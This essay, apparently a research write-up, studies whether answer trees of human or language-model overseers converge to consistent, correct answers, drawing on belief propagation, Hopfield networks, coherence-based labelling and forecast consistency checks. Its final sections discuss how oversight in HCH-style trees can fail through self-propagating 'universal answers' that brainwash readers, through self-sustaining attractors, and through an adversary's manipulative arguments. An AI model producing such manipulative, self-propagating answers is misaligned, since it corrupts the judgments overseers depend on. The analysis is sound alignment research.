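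Mooij and Kappen get a weaker requirement by asking when the update is a contraction. A small change in one incoming message changes an outgoing message by at most tanh|J| times as much, and each outgoing message depends on all the node's incoming messages but one. With the same coupling everywhere, convergence to a single fixed point is certain if, at every node:

(number of neighbours − 1) · tanh|J| < 1

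Suppose the council asks whether each of four nearby towns will build a bridge, and each town's decision is linked to the other three. A coupling of 0.5, which means 73% agreement, gives 2 tanh 0.5 = 0.92, which is below 1, so the messages converge. A coupling of 0.6, or 77% agreement, gives 1.07, so convergence is not guaranteed. The guarantee holds below 75% agreement, but that limit would fall to 62.5% if each decision were linked to five others.

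Mooij and Kappen consider only synchronous updates. But this contraction is in the maximum norm, so by the results on asynchronous editing, the messages also converge in any fair order, even when updates use old copies of messages. However, the factor of 0.92 is close to 1, so it may take 59 synchronous rounds to cut the error to 1% of its initial size, and if overseers get each message wrong by up to 0.02, the errors can build up to about 0.26.

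A sharper version of the test uses a matrix that combines the strengths of all the links in the network with a record of which messages feed into which. It requires the matrix's spectral radius to be below 1. On a tree the spectral radius is 0, which gives another proof of convergence. On a single loop of yes-or-no answers, it is below 1 unless neighbouring answers must always agree or always differ.

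Strong evidence at the nodes also helps, because an overseer who is nearly certain hardly reacts to neighbours. Suppose the coupling between the four towns is 0.6, but each town's own evidence alone makes a yes 98% likely. Mooij and Kappen's refined test then gives 0.73 instead of 1.07, which is low enough to guarantee convergence.

Convergence can be guaranteed less often as the number of links grows. Mooij and Kappen generated 50,000 random networks in which every variable was linked to every other. Their refined test guaranteed convergence in 39% of the networks with four variables, but in only 3% of those with eight. Passing the test is sufficient for convergence but not necessary, so some of the other networks may also converge.

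### Three different failures

The four-town example shows that convergence, a single fixed point and correct probabilities are separate properties. A positive coupling means that a town is more likely to build if another does, and a negative one means that it is less likely. In the first row, one town has evidence with log-odds of 1. In the other two rows, no town has evidence, so every probability should be 50%.

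| Coupling | What synchronous messages do | Belief propagation | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | converge to one fixed point | 91% for the town with evidence, 85% for the others | 73% and 68% |
| 0.6 | converge to one of two fixed points | 84% for every town, or 16% for every town | 50% |
| −0.6 | alternate forever if all start with the same slight tilt | 84% for every town, then 16% | 50% |

With a coupling of 0.6, neutral messages would stay at 50%, but any slight shared tilt grows by about 7% a round at first. The overseers end up confident in whichever answer the starting messages favored. With a coupling of −0.6, the tilt also grows but changes direction every round. Tatikonda and Jordan describe oscillation as jumping between different probability distributions on the computation tree.

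A designer can see when messages oscillate, and can check for multiple fixed points by restarting from different messages. Overconfidence is harder to detect. The coupling of 0.5 passes the contraction test, and every restart gives the same 91%. To find the error, the designer would have to compare that result with an exact calculation, which is impractical for large networks with many loops.

Mooij and Kappen point out that even when belief propagation converges, it isn't clear whether its probabilities are good approximations. They also mention the folklore that if the messages don't converge by themselves, forcing them to converge tends to give poor results. The negative coupling is an example. Moving each message only halfway to its new value stops the oscillation, and every town settles at the correct 50%. But the messages also imply that any two towns have a 77% chance of deciding differently,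 when the exact figure is 62%. A 77% chance is impossible for every pair at once, because when four towns each decide yes or no, at most four of the six pairs (67%) can differ. So although the pairs' probabilities agree about each individual town, no set of probabilities for all four towns together is consistent with them.

Watanabe and Fukumizu (2011) note in *Loopy Belief Propagation, Bethe Free Energy and Graph Zeta Function* that on a graph with a single loop, belief propagation converges to a single fixed point, and that for yes-or-no variables it correctly identifies the likelier answer at each node. This holds in the forecast example, where 97% and 79% both favour yes. An overseer could therefore use the result to choose between yes and no, but not to weigh the chance of a mistake against its consequences. These guarantees do not extend to graphs with several loops.

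When only a few shared nodes cause the loops, a program can get exact probabilities by trying each possible answer at those nodes. In the bridge tree, it runs belief propagation once assuming the forecast is right and once assuming it is wrong. Either assumption cuts the loop, so both runs are exact, and the program averages their results, weighted by how well each assumption fits the evidence.

### Belief propagation on claims written by models

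*A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the tree method to language models' own claims. To check a statement, a model writes related claims beneath it, up to two levels deep. It can split the statement into parts, write premises that support or contradict it, or write corrected versions. For premises and corrections, a separate language model classifies each claim as following from, implying, contradicting or being equivalent to the one above. The original model also scores most of the claims for how likely they are to be true.

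The method treats these scores as noisy evidence. In a set of labelled biographies, 65% of true statements got a score of at least 0.9, but so did 32% of false ones. A score that high therefore only roughly doubles the odds that a statement is true. The program combines the scores from the leaves up to the root. It needs no downward messages, because only the root's probability matters.

In one example from Hou and colleagues, the model gives a score of only 0.1 to a true statement about what determines a star's temperature. By their figures, that score alone gives the statement a 29% chance of being true. The probability rises to 43% if the model also gives a score above 0.9 to a claim that follows from the statement and a score below 0.2 to a claim that contradicts it. Two such claims aren't enough to correct the mistake, which is why the method builds larger trees.

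Hou and colleagues measured how often a method ranks a false statement as more suspicious than a true one. On science statements with GPT-3.5, belief tree propagation did so 79.1% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the model's own scores and 77.4% for SelfCheckGPT, which samples further responses and looks for contradictions. On biographies, SelfCheckGPT scored 82.6% and belief tree propagation 80.7%. Splitting statements into parts, without the other two strategies, reached only 67.9% on the science statements, which is worse than building no tree. The number of claims also grows exponentially with the tree's depth.

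The calculation is exact for the tree as modelled, but it assumes that scoring errors at different nodes are independent once the truth of the claims is known. A single model writes and scores the claims, so if it has a misconception about stars, the same error may appear at several nodes, and the program will count it each time. This is the same problem as the shared forecast, except that the tree has no node for the misconception.

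Later systems allow loops. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) links claims to retrieved passages, and passages to one another. Each link is labelled with whether one text supports or contradicts the other, and how strongly. In one example, one passage supports a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9, which leaves the claim 32% likely. Adding a third passage that contradicts the second raises this to 59%. The system approximates these probabilities with a method other than belief propagation.

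*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) pairs a language model with a form of belief propagation on a graph with loops. Each message leaves out the receiver's contribution, and the paper describes the result as only approximate. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) runs damped belief propagation on graphs built from sentences. All 44 of its tests converged within 20 rounds, most in two or three, but its graphs were shallow and well structured, and an answer tree with many links between branches may be neither.

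### What overseers would have to record

Ought's nodes hold one reply, which goes to the parent. To use belief propagation, an overseer would need to write a separate message to each neighbour. The traffic overseer might write to the factory overseer, "Apart from what you told us, we have no reason to expect the factory to open." If the messages were log-odds, a program could subtract the receiver's contribution from the total, but an overseer can't reliably disregard an argument they have already read, so the system would have to hide the receiver's argument while they write. A tree of 500 nodes has 499 links, so overseers would have to write 998 messages per round, two for each link.

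Each link would also need a record of how the two answers depend on each other. A probability for the wrong question may carry no information. For example, suppose a bridge and its access road will each be finished in one of two equally likely years, and the parent asks whether they will open together. If one overseer knows only the bridge's date and another knows only the road's, both must answer 50%. If they report the dates instead, the parent has the answer. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) studies when reports of local probabilities are enough for a joint prediction, and distinguishes information lost in the message from failures to send relevant evidence or to use it.

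Messages would also have to include their sources. *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes a system close to belief propagation in words. Its agents forward the original evidence sentences that a receiver lacks, and the system cancels duplicates. This improved accuracy and used fewer tokens, but much of the gain was lost when agents also sent their own reasoning and answers.

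A list of sources helps only if the overseer uses it properly. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, gave two small language models reports marked as relays of earlier ones. After eight relays with no new evidence, models trained in the ordinary way had shifted by about 1.0 and 1.1 in log-odds, enough to move a probability from 50% to roughly 75%. Training the models to keep their answers unchanged when a report adds nothing new cut the shift by about 90%, and they still responded to new evidence.

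Telling a model that reports share a source can also make it discount them too much. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), Gemini Pro accepted 64% of claims backed by a single unlabelled news report and 76% of claims backed by three copies of a report. It accepted none when the three copies came with a note that they were from one source.

Two reports from one source may still be worth more than one. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested models on reports that were each right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from the same source are worth three reports if their errors are independent, 1.70 if the correlation between their errors is 0.3, and one if they are copies. Given these details, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed the reports almost perfectly. Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three copies as worth 2.9 reports.

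Shao and colleagues then told the models to count only the earliest report from each source. This helped Haiku when reports were copies. But when the reports' errors were independent, it made the two stronger models discard good evidence, and their probabilities were typically off by about 21 percentage points. Overseers would therefore need to record both which reports share a source and how closely those reports depend on each other.

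Overseers could pass on the evidence itself instead of summaries, with a label on each item. A program would merge the lists it receives and keep one copy of each item, so evidence that returned through a loop would not be counted twice. With a fixed set of documents, the lists can only grow until every overseer has everything that can reach them, and the final lists are the same whatever the order of updates, as long as that order is fair. But in a connected tree with one document at each of 500 nodes, every overseer would eventually receive all 500 documents, so nobody would be working on only a small part of the problem.

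## Does removing local inconsistencies make the whole tree consistent?

An overseer who fixes a visible inconsistency may create another out of view. Editing must still eventually stop if every edit lowers a single score for the whole tree and the tree has finitely many possible states, because no state can then occur twice. But it can stop while inconsistencies remain. Even if all the pages agree wherever they overlap, there may be no single account of the world that fits every page.

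### A score that every edit lowers

The standard example is a network that the physicist John Hopfield proposed in 1982 as a model of memory. As *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* describes it, each node is either +1 or −1, and the network updates one randomly chosen node at a time. In an answer tree, +1 can stand for yes and −1 for no. Let sᵢ be the answer at node i, bᵢ the weight of the overseer's own evidence for yes, and Jᵢⱼ the influence of node j on node i. The overseer adds these up:

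hᵢ = bᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ, with j running over all neighbours of i

If the total is positive the overseer writes yes, if it is negative the overseer writes no, and if it is zero the old answer stays. Hopfield's argument requires symmetric influences, which means that Jᵢⱼ = Jⱼᵢ for every pair. The score, called the energy, is then:

E = −Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ − Σ bᵢ sᵢ, counting each pair once

The energy terms that contain the answer at node i add up to −sᵢhᵢ. Changing that answer reverses the sign of this sum, so the energy changes by 2sᵢhᵢ. An overseer changes an answer only when sᵢ and hᵢ have opposite signs, which makes 2sᵢhᵢ negative, so every edit lowers the energy. A network with finitely many states must run out of such edits, which completes the proof in *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026).

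This argument still holds when overseers are reluctant to change an earlier answer, even though that reluctance violates Robert's condition. Overseers who change an answer only when the case against it is strong make fewer edits, but each edit still lowers the energy.

Suppose three towns, A, B and C, must each decide whether to accept a shared toll card. Each pair of towns has an influence of 1, because the card is more useful if the other towns accept it, and each town's own evidence adds 0.5 in favour. At the start, A answers yes, B and C answer no, and the energy is 1.5.

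| Order of editing | Answers for A, B and C | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| A first | no, no, no | −1.5 |
| B first | yes, yes, no | 0.5 |
| then C | yes, yes, yes | −4.5 |

If A's overseer edits first, everyone then passes, although all three towns would prefer the state in the last row. The state where editing stops is a local minimum, because changing any one answer would raise the energy by 3 and no overseer can change two.

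Local revision can run forever if the influences between nodes aren't symmetric. In the yes-or-no loop of traffic and delay, the two influences have opposite signs, and the loop returns to its first state after four edits. No score can fall with every edit, because the first state would then have to score lower than itself. The positive loop of traffic, toll and revenue can also run forever, because each overseer reads a node whose own overseer doesn't read theirs.

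However, the two influences on a link in a tree can differ in strength, as long as both are nonzero and have the same sign. A designer can then multiply each overseer's total by a positive number, chosen from the root downward, so that the two influences on every link become equal. This rescaling doesn't change what anybody writes.

*Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) notes that some applications use asymmetric networks to store more, although these networks are not guaranteed to converge. *Learning About Learning* (2026) points out that even symmetric networks lose this guarantee when edits are simultaneous.

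### How many edits it takes

A tree with n yes-or-no answers has 2ⁿ states, so the argument from finitely many states allows an enormous number of edits. *Representing Fitness Landscapes by Valued Constraints* (Kaznatcheev, 2019) gives a much smaller limit for scores that, like the energy, are sums of terms for single answers and for pairs. If the answers are yes or no and the pairs form a tree, there can be at most n(n+1)/2 improving edits, or 125,250 for 500 answers.

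The limit depends on both conditions. *Local search for valued constraint satisfaction parameterized by treedepth* (Kaznatcheev, 2024) cites the earlier result that runs can be exponentially long even on a tree once answers can take three values. Links between branches can also make runs exponentially long. *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents* (Cohen, Jeavons and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which triangles of yes-or-no answers all share one answer. With 4n + 1 answers, some runs take 10·2ⁿ − 9 edits, each an improvement. For 81 answers (n = 20), that is more than 10 million edits.

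The number of edits needed depends heavily on their order. From any state of the same 81 answers, some sequence of at most 242 improving edits reaches a local minimum. On a tree, some sequence does so by changing each answer at most once. But no overseer can tell which edit begins a short sequence, and Cohen and colleagues report that in more tangled networks, every sequence from certain states is exponentially long. They don't expect any fast method to exist for finding even a local minimum in general.

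These examples require influences of very different strengths. In the 81-answer network, the strongest group of links is about 6 × 10¹⁹ times as strong as the weakest. If every link had a strength of 1 and no overseer had separate evidence, each edit would lower the network's energy by at least 2. With m links, its energy would be between −m and m, so it would settle within m edits. Designers can get a similar limit by rejecting any edit that improves the score by less than a set amount, though the tree may then stop slightly short of a local minimum.

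### Local Inconsistency Resolution

Samiei, Shakerinava and colleagues (2026), in *Local Inconsistency Resolution*, turn the repair of inconsistencies into a general algorithm. It works on a collection of probability statements that may contradict one another. Each statement a gives probabilities pₐ(T|S) for some variables T given others S, and has a confidence βₐ. To score the collection, take any joint distribution μ over all the variables and add up how far it departs from each statement:

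Score(μ) = Σ βₐ · D( μ(S,T) ‖ pₐ(T|S) μ(S) )

Here D is relative entropy, a measure of difference that is zero when two distributions are the same. The inconsistency of the collection is the lowest score of any μ. If a single distribution satisfies all the statements, the inconsistency is zero. The full version can also penalise a distribution for not matching an assumed causal structure, but most of the paper's examples omit this penalty.

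Each round of the algorithm has three steps:

- Choose an attention mask, which sets how much each statement counts in this round. A weight of zero hides the statement.
- Choose a control mask, which sets how freely each statement may change. Zero freezes it.
- Calculate the inconsistency of the visible statements and change the ones under control in the direction that lowers it fastest.

An overseer in an answer tree has a fixed attention mask, which covers the node and its neighbours, and a fixed control mask, which covers only the node.

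An overseer lowers the inconsistency among the nodes it sees, which is not the same as the inconsistency of the whole tree. Suppose four equally weighted nodes each contain an estimate of the chance of heavy traffic. The toll node has 80%, while the traffic, delay and shops nodes have 50%. The traffic overseer sees only the toll node, so it raises the traffic node's estimate to 80%.

| Traffic estimate | Inconsistency the overseer sees | Inconsistency of all four |
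|---|---|---|
| 50%, before the edit | 0.105 | 0.163 |
| 80%, after the edit | 0 | 0.211 |

The overseer has removed all the visible inconsistency but increased the total. If all four nodes had been visible, the best choice would have been about 61%, which lowers the total to 0.144. When the overseer next attends to the delay node, the estimate returns to 50%, and if the overseer keeps alternating between the two nodes, the estimate keeps alternating between the two values. Each edit removes all the inconsistency visible at that step, but the tree never settles. This can't happen in a symmetric Hopfield network, because the overseer can see every answer that affects the energy terms an edit changes.

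Samiei and colleagues prove little about convergence. If the algorithm can adjust only unconditional statements, such as "traffic will be heavy with probability 50%", then under some technical conditions the inconsistency is a convex function of their probabilities, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Convexity can fail for conditional statements, such as "if the toll is high, traffic will be heavy with probability 20%". The paper lists the conditions under which the algorithm converges as an open question.

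They also prove that, for suitable masks, the algorithm's possible runs are exactly those of belief propagation under different message schedules. Like belief propagation, the algorithm can therefore oscillate or settle on overconfident probabilities.

In experiments, a narrow view did well if it covered the right things. Samiei and colleagues built four graphs, each with four to seven variables and randomly chosen, conflicting probabilities. They ran the algorithm for 20 rounds with different attention masks. The last column gives the distance between the best-fitting joint distributions before and after, on a scale from 0 to 1.

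| Visible statements | Inconsistency removed | Change in the joint distribution |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.2% | 0.39 |
| All that involve one randomly chosen variable | 99.4% | 0.32 |
| A random half | 72.2% | 0.26 |

The view centred on one variable most resembles what an overseer sees, and it removed as much inconsistency as the full view. But the algorithm could adjust every statement it saw, while an overseer edits one node. Twenty random choices also cover most of a graph with seven variables, but only a small part of a tree with 500 nodes.

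The last column matters because, as Samiei and colleagues point out, deleting every belief would also remove all inconsistency. The choice of control mask matters too. If the root recommends building the bridge and the toll is too high, an overseer could resolve the conflict by changing the recommendation, the toll or the evidence about traffic. Samiei and colleagues write that changing beliefs about the world to suit a decision is like wishful thinking and may cause more inconsistency later. Most overseers should therefore be unable to change nodes that record observations.

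### Searching for coherent labels

Language models can also look for answers that fit together when nobody supplies the correct ones. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduce a method called Internal Coherence Maximization, which labels a set of examples by raising this score:

U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

Mutual predictability is the sum, over all examples, of the log probability that the model assigns to an example's label when given all the other labelled examples. Contradictions are pairs of labelled examples that break a simple rule, such as the rule that two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be right. The number α sets the balance between the two and usually starts at 50.

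The search begins with eight randomly labelled examples. At each step the program picks an example, which may already have a label, and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels. It then repairs contradictions pair by pair, choosing the consistent pair of labels with the highest score. If the new set of labels has a higher score, the program keeps it. If the score falls, the program still keeps the new set with probability exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the negative change in score and T is a temperature that starts at 10 and falls during the search.

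Accepting some harmful edits helps the search escape poor local optima, but it also removes the guarantee that editing stops. Wen and colleagues' cooling formula leaves the temperature at about 1 after 10,000 steps, so the program would still accept a one-point loss more than a third of the time. The search ends because it has a fixed number of steps.

Wen and colleagues trained Llama models on the resulting labels and compared them with the same models trained on reference labels.

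| Task | Accuracy with coherent labels | Accuracy with reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The reference labels in the first three tasks were correct, and coherence was nearly as useful as those labels. In the fourth task they came from human annotators, and coherence was more useful than this ordinary human labelling. The method failed when the desired concept was arbitrary. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, it did no better than chance.

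The search also often got stuck near its starting point when it began with random labels on all the examples. Starting with only a few wrong labels did much less harm, because later steps could correct them. Without the penalty for contradictions, the search on the helpfulness task almost always ended with the same label on every example.

That last failure shows the limits of checking each answer against the others. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains that mutual predictability is an easier-to-compute substitute for the joint probability of all the labels. Suppose two labels must match, and the model assigns 90% probability to both being yes and 10% to both being no. Once one label is known, the other is certain, so both combinations get a perfect score for mutual predictability, although one is nine times as likely. Two overseers who each check their answer only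 against the other's would be equally satisfied with either combination.

The method also uses a far wider view than an overseer has, since it scores each label against all the rest.

### Repairing inconsistent forecasts

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured what happens to a whole set of forecasts when a program repairs one kind of inconsistency. They treat forecasts as prices. If a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, a trader can bet against both and profit whoever wins. The size of the inconsistency is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

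The bets that earn this profit also define a consistent set of probabilities, which the program uses as the repaired forecast. To repair a forecast by negation, it prompts GPT-4o-mini for the chance that an event will happen and, separately, the chance that it won't, then adjusts the two so that they add up to 100%. It can repeat this with the repaired forecasts as input.

After four rounds, the forecasts were much more consistent on negation but less consistent overall. The last row shows the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the forecasts, so lower is better.

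| Measure | Before | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 0.036 | 0.004 |
| Two wordings of a question get the same forecast | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| "A and B" is compatible with A and with B | 0.006 | 0.035 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B) | 0.062 | 0.131 |
| Average violation over ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 |

The program corrected its answers for A, B and "A and B" by checking each against the answer for its negation, but it didn't compare the three with one another. Like the traffic overseer, it lowered the score it was working on but raised the total.

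Other repairs did better. One compares the model's forecast for A with its forecasts for A if a related event B happens and if it doesn't. Four such repairs, each with a new related event, lowered the average violation to 0.017 and the Brier score to 0.173, possibly because each repair adds a new consideration, while using the negation only repeats the same question. Overall, though, Paleka and colleagues saw no reliable improvement in accuracy, or in checks other than the one being repaired.

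Enforcing even one kind of check may take many rounds of revision. Suppose a model forecasts 50% for a question, 60% for a paraphrase of it, and 70% for a paraphrase of that paraphrase. Averaging each forecast with the next moves the first two to about 55% and 65%, so they still disagree. Paleka and colleagues prove that if the repeated repairs converge to probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, the violation of the repaired check shrinks to zero. Paraphrasing is the only check for which they give a condition that ensures convergence. The repairs converge if the model's original forecasts approach a fixed value as the chain of paraphrases gets longer.

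Repairing every kind of inconsistency at once would be expensive. One round over all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question, so four nested rounds take 49⁴, or about 5.8 million, and cost roughly $2,500. A forecaster can also pass the checks on negation, paraphrases and related events trivially, by answering 50% to everything.

### When agreement between pages is enough

Suppose overseers have removed every disagreement between any two pages. If each page gives one definite answer to every question it mentions, those answers combine into a single account. This can fail when pages leave several possibilities open or contain probabilities.

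Suppose A, B and C are yes-or-no answers. One page requires A to differ from B, another requires B to differ from C, and a third requires C to differ from A. Each page allows either value for each of its answers, so any two pages are compatible on the answer they share. Any two of the requirements can also be met together, but all three can't, because at least two of the three answers must be the same.

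Editing can't remove this conflict. Suppose each of the three answers has its own overseer, who tries to make it differ from the other two. The influences are symmetric, so each edit lowers the energy, and soon all the overseers pass. At least one pair of answers still matches, because no state makes all three differ.

Pairwise agreement guarantees a joint solution, whatever the pages contain, exactly when the overlaps between pages are acyclic. This means that the pages can be arranged in a tree, called a join tree, so that if two pages mention the same question, so does every page on the path between them. Nikolai Vorob'ev proved this for probabilities in 1962, and Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis proved a version for database tables in 1983. Atserias and Kolaitis (2020), in *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings*, derive both from a more general result.

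The proof builds the joint solution one page at a time, moving outward through the join tree. Any question that a new page shares with the pages already included must also appear on the page that the new page attaches to. Those two pages agree on the questions they share, so the new page agrees with all the pages already included.

An answer tree is a tree of questions, but it need not be a join tree. Suppose the council's root page relies on sub-questions about traffic and shops, and both of those depend on whether the town will grow:

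| Page | Questions mentioned | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Root | traffic, shops | shops open by the bridge exactly when traffic is heavy |
| Traffic | traffic, growth | traffic is heavy exactly when the town grows |
| Shops | shops, growth | shops open by the bridge exactly when the town doesn't grow, because growth would bring a mall elsewhere |

All three pages agree wherever they overlap, because each allows any single answer to be yes or no. But if the town grows, traffic is heavy and no shops open. If it doesn't grow, traffic is light and shops open. Both outcomes contradict the root page. The pages don't form a join tree, because growth appears on two pages but not on the root page between them, and no other arrangement of the three forms one either. Unlike feedback loops, loops of this kind can exist even if every answer depends only on the answers below it.

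A program can test for cycles in the overlaps without understanding the questions. It uses Graham's algorithm, which repeatedly deletes any question that appears on only one page and any page whose remaining questions all appear on another page. If this deletes everything, the overlaps are acyclic. With the three pages above, the program can't delete anything.

The remedy is to add growth to the root page. The root overseer must then agree with the other pages on which combinations of traffic, shops and growth are possible, not just on each answer separately. No combination is possible, so the contradiction shows on one page.

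This remedy works against the purpose of the tree, which was to let each overseer see only a small part of the problem. If 30 yes-or-no questions appear in distant branches, the pages between them may have to cover more than a billion combinations. There is also no easy way to keep the pages small and check the whole tree directly. *Structure and Complexity of Bag Consistency* (2020) considers tables that record how often each combination occurs. A program can quickly check whether the tables all fit together if their overlaps are acyclic, but the problem is NP-complete for any fixed cyclic pattern.

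## Why can a stable and consistent tree still be wrong?

Suppose every overseer in the bridge tree writes the same answer whatever is on the page: a cost of $16,000, 8,000 cars, an 8-minute delay, a $2 toll and "build". The tree settles after one sweep, its answers fit together, and the order of editing doesn't affect the outcome. It gets the best possible result on the contraction test, c = 0. But its advice to the council could still be wrong, because it would be the same if the bridge cost ten times as much.

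A tree's answers are useful only if changes in the evidence reach the root. A designer therefore needs strong influence from the leaves, but weak influence around loops so that revision converges.

### Letting the evidence through

Weakening every link would make a tree contract, but it would also reduce the effect of the evidence on the root answer. If each answer passes on 80% of any change in the answer below it, a change at a leaf shrinks to 41% of its size after four levels and 11% after ten. By Robert's theorem, this weakening is unnecessary in a tree without loops.

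Overseers in a loop can settle on a wrong answer if they trust one another more than the evidence. Suppose two overseers estimate the chance that the factory will open, and each gives 99% weight to the other's estimate and 1% to their own evidence. Both estimates are at 10% when new evidence arrives that points to 90%. This would raise each estimate by only 0.8 percentage points. If overseers leave an answer alone when it would change by less than 2 points, both estimates stay at 10%. With equal weights, they would rise to 87.5% in five rounds and stop there. In both cases the tree is stable and the overseers agree.

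Making overseers react more strongly to everything does not solve the problem, because they may then spoil good answers, just as language models can break correct programs when revising them.

### Several solutions to HCH

In HCH, a person answers questions with the help of copies of himself, who have the same help. Commenting on paulfchristiano's post, cousin_it pointed out that this defines HCH only as a fixed point, and that there are probably many. One might contain a "universal answer", a text that brainwashes whoever reads it into writing the same text. Every copy would read it in the other copies' answers and write it again. In another, everyone might be irrationally convinced that God exists and that nobody can communicate the proof. cousin_it asked whether a practical approximation of HCH would find the right fixed point.

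Christiano agreed that HCH has a class of solutions if some chains of sub-questions never end. He thought ruling out a bad solution would take work, and he wouldn't count on any method "magically finding the answer".

A stable and consistent tree can be wrong even if no overseer has been brainwashed. In an example from a related online discussion, one overseer answers "What is 8 − 5?" with 2 because another has written that 2 + 5 = 8. The other wrote this because the first had written that 8 − 5 = 2. Each step is valid algebra, and both overseers would pass. Nobody would make this mistake with such small numbers, but with long equations an overseer might be able to check the step and not the result.

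A budget ends every chain of questions and so leaves only one solution, but that solution can still be wrong. Suppose an overseer with a budget of three must find 100 + 100 and asks for 2 × 100 with a budget of two. The second overseer asks for 100 + 100 with a budget of one. The third can't ask anything and guesses 150. The other two correctly reason that the question they asked is equivalent to the one they were given, so they also answer 150. A larger budget only makes the chain longer. Requiring each sub-question to be easier than the question it helps answer would fix this, but "easier" is hard to define outside arithmetic.

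Universal answers could also arise in a tree whose chains all end. The tree with ten levels and ten queries per person has about 1.1 billion people. Suppose each has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a universal answer unprompted. If every reader passes it on, the probability that one reaches the root is 67%. If each reader passes it on only half the time, the probability is below 0.3%. Each level has ten times as many people as the level above, so the deepest levels are the most likely source of a universal answer that reaches the root only if readers pass it on more than one time in ten.

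### Attractors that repair themselves

An attractor here is a set of answers such that an overseer who reads one of them writes another from the same set. Charlie Steiner, who has written about whether HCH would give good advice, considers attractors a more realistic worry if they don't depend on exact wording. A pattern of flashing lights that brainwashes its viewers is a poor attractor, because a slightly inaccurate copy would no longer work. In attractors that last, the next reader's normal habits correct small departures from the pattern. Steiner's example is very sad text that leads its readers to write very sad text. He expects the strongest attractors to look like ordinary human nature taken to an extreme.

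Such answers can do harm without being malicious. They survive because of how people think and feel, so they may displace better reasoning. Steiner worries most about philosophical questions, where a person at the root might ask many copies for arguments that could change his mind and get back the ones best at sustaining themselves.

Questions can have attractors too. The most useful one is to ask nothing, since every branch has to end. A harmful one arises if overseers respond to a question about malaria vaccines by asking about malaria drugs, and vice versa, because the branch then alternates between the two and never ends.

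For answers, Steiner uses a looser definition, because an overseer also reads the question and the other replies, which can break the pattern. He calls a set of answers a probable attractor if overseers who read an answer from the set usually give an answer that is also in it. How likely a pattern is to persist depends on the tree's depth. If this happens 90% of the time at each level, a pattern that starts at the bottom has a 35% chance of surviving ten levels. At 99%, the chance is 90%.

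A commenter described HCH in a way that makes its fixed points easier to study. Messages have a maximum length, so a finite, though enormous, table can list a reply to every message. A person receives one message and can look up anything in the table before replying. Repeating this for every message produces a new table. The original table is a solution of HCH exactly when the new table is identical to it.

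If the person always responds the same way to the same message and table, repeating this procedure must end in a cycle, because there are only finitely many tables. The cycle may be a single table, which is then a solution. But if the person answers some question by looking up its current answer in the table and writing the opposite, the table never settles. By Robert's argument, the reply to a question is final after k repetitions if all its chains of sub-questions end within k levels.

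The commenter acknowledged that the cycle may take a very long time to appear, and suggested that training each table on a random mix of earlier ones would lead to a steady distribution. Steiner replied that he was less interested in fixed points of the table than in properties that pass from the answers a person reads to the answer they write. Such a property can persist without a fixed point, since a table could keep changing forever while every reply in it remained very sad.

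Another commenter defended the general approach of imitating people, arguing that if human researchers can solve the alignment problem, a sufficiently reliable imitation of them should solve it too, given enough time. If the imitation would end up in a strange attractor, human research would end up there anyway. Steiner agreed that a person's thinking over a lifetime may also have attractors, but argued that HCH differs because everyone in it has the same psychology, passes on far less than a person can remember from one day to the next, and is expected to produce an answer. The commenter replied that the tree could include many different people, and that they could write research notes instead of answers, although reading the notes would take time.

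In the defence, HCH only has to meet the standard of human research, and an answer tree may not meet it. Ought's persistent nodes help a little because notes stay in each node and different overseers can edit the same node. But if a single language model fills every role, its tendencies can reinforce themselves throughout the tree. Short messages are also hard to avoid when each overseer works from a small page.

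### Beliefs that no argument would change

An overseer may accept an answer only because nobody has raised the right objection. Market making, a method proposed by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, sets a stricter standard by aiming for the belief a person would hold after hearing every further argument.

The method trains one model to predict the person's final answer and another, the adversary, to find the argument that will change this prediction most. The first model predicts again with the argument as input, and this repeats until the prediction stops changing. The person then reads the arguments and answers, and this answer shows how accurate the predictions were. Only the predicting model is used after training.

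The name comes from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. A trader who can influence the event, or release news about it, profits most by moving the price as far as possible. Once no such trader can move the price, it reflects everything they could do. In the bridge tree, the first prediction might be that the council will build the bridge. The adversary points out that the cost of collecting tolls was left out, and the prediction changes. It counts as settled only once no further argument would change it.

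Even this belief can be false. Hubinger himself worried that some bad arguments may convince people more than any good one, even after they have heard all the replies. The method would then correctly predict a mistaken belief. He thought the method would probably do better than a debate between two sides, because the person hears every position that might persuade them, but he wasn't confident of this. An adversary might also find an argument that changes the person's mind and persuades them to stop reading, which would work much like a universal answer.

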